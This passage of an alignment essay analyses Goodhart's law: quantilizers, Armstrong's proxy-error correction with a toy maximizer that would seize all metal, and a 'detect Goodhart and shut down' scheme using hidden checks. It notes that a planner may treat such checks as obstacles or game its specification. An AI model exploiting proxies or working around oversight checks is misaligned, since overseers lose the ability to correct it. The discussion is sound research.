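Demski himself found serious faults in this approach. Once someone translates a piece of feedback into a change in probabilities, the system can't reinterpret it later. The process can also settle on many different distributions, including what he calls "lots of crazy fixed points". If most of the starting candidates are malign, they could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs. By the time anyone looked, the malign candidates would be gone and couldn't be penalized.

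Repetition also weakens the bound. If each round draws on the previous round's output and q is 10 per cent, each round can make a disaster ten times as likely, so a risk of one in a million could become a certainty after six rounds. For the scheme to work, each round would have to reduce the danger by more than quantilizing increases it, which seems to require candidates that are already good at recognizing danger. By December 2020, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

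### Correcting the estimate instead

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong proposes telling the agent how its proxy fails and letting it maximize as before. Let U be the proxy, V the true goal, and W the error V − U. If the agent thinks that any error W is exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel. The policy with the highest expected V is then the one with the highest U, so knowing that the proxy is imperfect doesn't change which policy the agent chooses.

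But people who worry about Goodhart's law know more than that. Armstrong's example is a factory that should make nails but counts straight pieces of metal. They expect that an agent with the power to maximize the count would leave them worse off than some default policy would. Writing E for expected values, this means

E[V | default] > E[V | maximize U].

Substituting U + W for V and rearranging gives

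E[W | default] − E[W | maximize U] > E[U | maximize U] − E[U | default].

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy gets a higher U than the one that maximizes it. The error must therefore be worse under the maximizing policy than under the default, and by more than the gain in U. In the table, the agent considers only one possible error and its opposite.

| Policy | Metal pieces, U | V if the error is W | V if the error is −W |
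|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest expansion | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Take over the world's metal | 100 | −20 | 220 |

If W and −W are equally likely, the average V equals U and the agent takes over the world's metal. If the agent also knows that this takeover would be worse than the default, it can rule out −W, and it then chooses the modest expansion. That choice looks cautious, but the agent is still maximizing expected value.

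The example works because the agent has so few possibilities to consider. A commenter pointed out that if W can be almost anything, an agent that learns one policy is bad learns little about similar ones. It might still take over all the world's metal except for one mine. The agent needs to know how errors at one policy are related to errors at another. It also needs to know how large the errors can get, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the damage depends on the tail of the error distribution.

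Getting such knowledge from examples takes many labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers training on a substitute reward when there are K separate kinds of bad answer and n randomly drawn answers are labelled. It proves that, on average, at least K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ kinds remain unlabelled, even if every labelled answer is bad. With 1,000 kinds and 3,000 labels, about 50 remain.

Armstrong's method and Taylor's are similar in that both maximize something. Taylor showed that a quantilizer maximizes the value it can guarantee when it knows only that the proxy never underrates actions and, on average under the trusted distribution, overrates them by less than some limit. An agent that knows more about its proxy's errors can do better, but it may overestimate how much it knows. Armstrong's corrected estimate is also a stated standard, so according to the recursive argument it will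 have errors that W doesn't include.

### Four reasons to be cautious

Bob, whose computed optimum did worse than Alice's rule of thumb, could still ask why he should use any of these methods. If Alice doubts that there is a true goal, she can't reply that the methods bring him closer to it.

She could say that caution does better on most of the standards people might reasonably use. Suppose the town has 10 expresses and 10 local buses, and can either stop there or replace every local bus with an express. If a local bus is worth w expresses, stopping is worth 10 + 10w and replacing them all is worth 20, so stopping is better whenever w is above 1. That is true for three of the five standards w = 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, but if someone adds 0.25 and 0.75 to the list, it is true for only three of seven. The argument assumes that the list is fair and that every standard on it counts equally. Majority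 preferences can also form a cycle. If three standards rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three standards.

Her case is much stronger when all the standards agree. Having 10 expresses and 10 local buses is better than having 2 expresses and 10 local buses for any w, as long as expresses are worth something. But the standards rarely all agree on hard choices, and Bob would have accepted this one anyway.

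Alice could instead appeal to what people will endorse after further reflection, as Nadia came to endorse staying. This assumes that later judgments are better than earlier ones. If the town gives up its local buses, the people who depended on them may buy cars or move away, and a survey five years later may find that everyone who remains approves. A survey after the cautious plan might find the same. To discount the approval of the bold plan, Alice has to say what makes reflection go well, and that standard could also be wrong.

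A third reason is that caution leaves people able to correct the goal. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary and hiding some of the descriptions from the planner. For example, a planner might be given the goal of putting hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. The hidden checks could include whether the plan uses the kitchen kettle, makes loud noises or changes the number of people in the house. If a plan made without these checks passes them, that is good evidence the goal was well specified. If the plan fails them, the system shuts down and people rework the goal.

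The post acknowledges that people could keep reworking the goal until a version passes the checks, which would amount to training on them. A planner that knows about the checks may also treat them as an obstacle. To deal with this, the post proposes giving the system the goal "pursue the task if its specification is correct, and otherwise shut down", so that it has a reason to find out whether the specification is correct. The system must not be able to gain by influencing the answer, which may be hard to arrange.

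A commenter objected that exploiting a badly specified goal is structurally no different from finding a clever, unexpected solution, and that people choose between the two names according to whether they like the result. The post's author replied that a plan that exploits a badly specified goal takes advantage of the difference between the specification and "our actual goal". This reply assumes that we have an actual goal, which the recursive argument questions. But the checks don't depend on that assumption, since someone who wants coffee can object to a stranger in the kitchen without having a complete account of what they want.

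A large change can be easier to correct than a series of small ones. If the town reassigns all its drivers to expresses for a month but keeps the local buses in a garage, it can reverse the change. It may be unable to undo smaller steps, such as selling one local bus a year. But nothing is completely reversible, since somebody may miss a hospital appointment during the trial month. People have to judge which losses matter, consider what would be lost by waiting, and trust whoever makes the corrections later.

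Alice's remaining option is to show Bob that he fails by his own standard. If the town puts all its money into 20 expresses and 12 of them break down in the first winter, it has 8, fewer than if it had stopped at 10. Alice can show that this was a mistake without mentioning local buses. Because her argument uses only Bob's standard, it can correct his errors about how to get what he wants, but not what he wants. If all 20 expresses run perfectly, he has succeeded. Even if they break down, he can add breakdowns to his model, as he could with the lawsuit.

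People have a reason to be more careful when they expect their values to change. Suppose Nadia has a job offer to answer today but could ask for another day. She expects that after a night's thought, the job will seem worth either 8 or 2, with equal probability, while staying where she is will still be worth 4. If she accepts now, the expected value is 5. If she waits, she will take the job if it seems worth 8 and stay if it seems worth 2, for an average of 6, so waiting is better if the delay lowers that average by less than 1. This reasoning requires her to trust tomorrow's judgment more than today's, but it doesn't require a final standard. If she expected the recruiter to spend the evening flattering her, she might do better to decide now.
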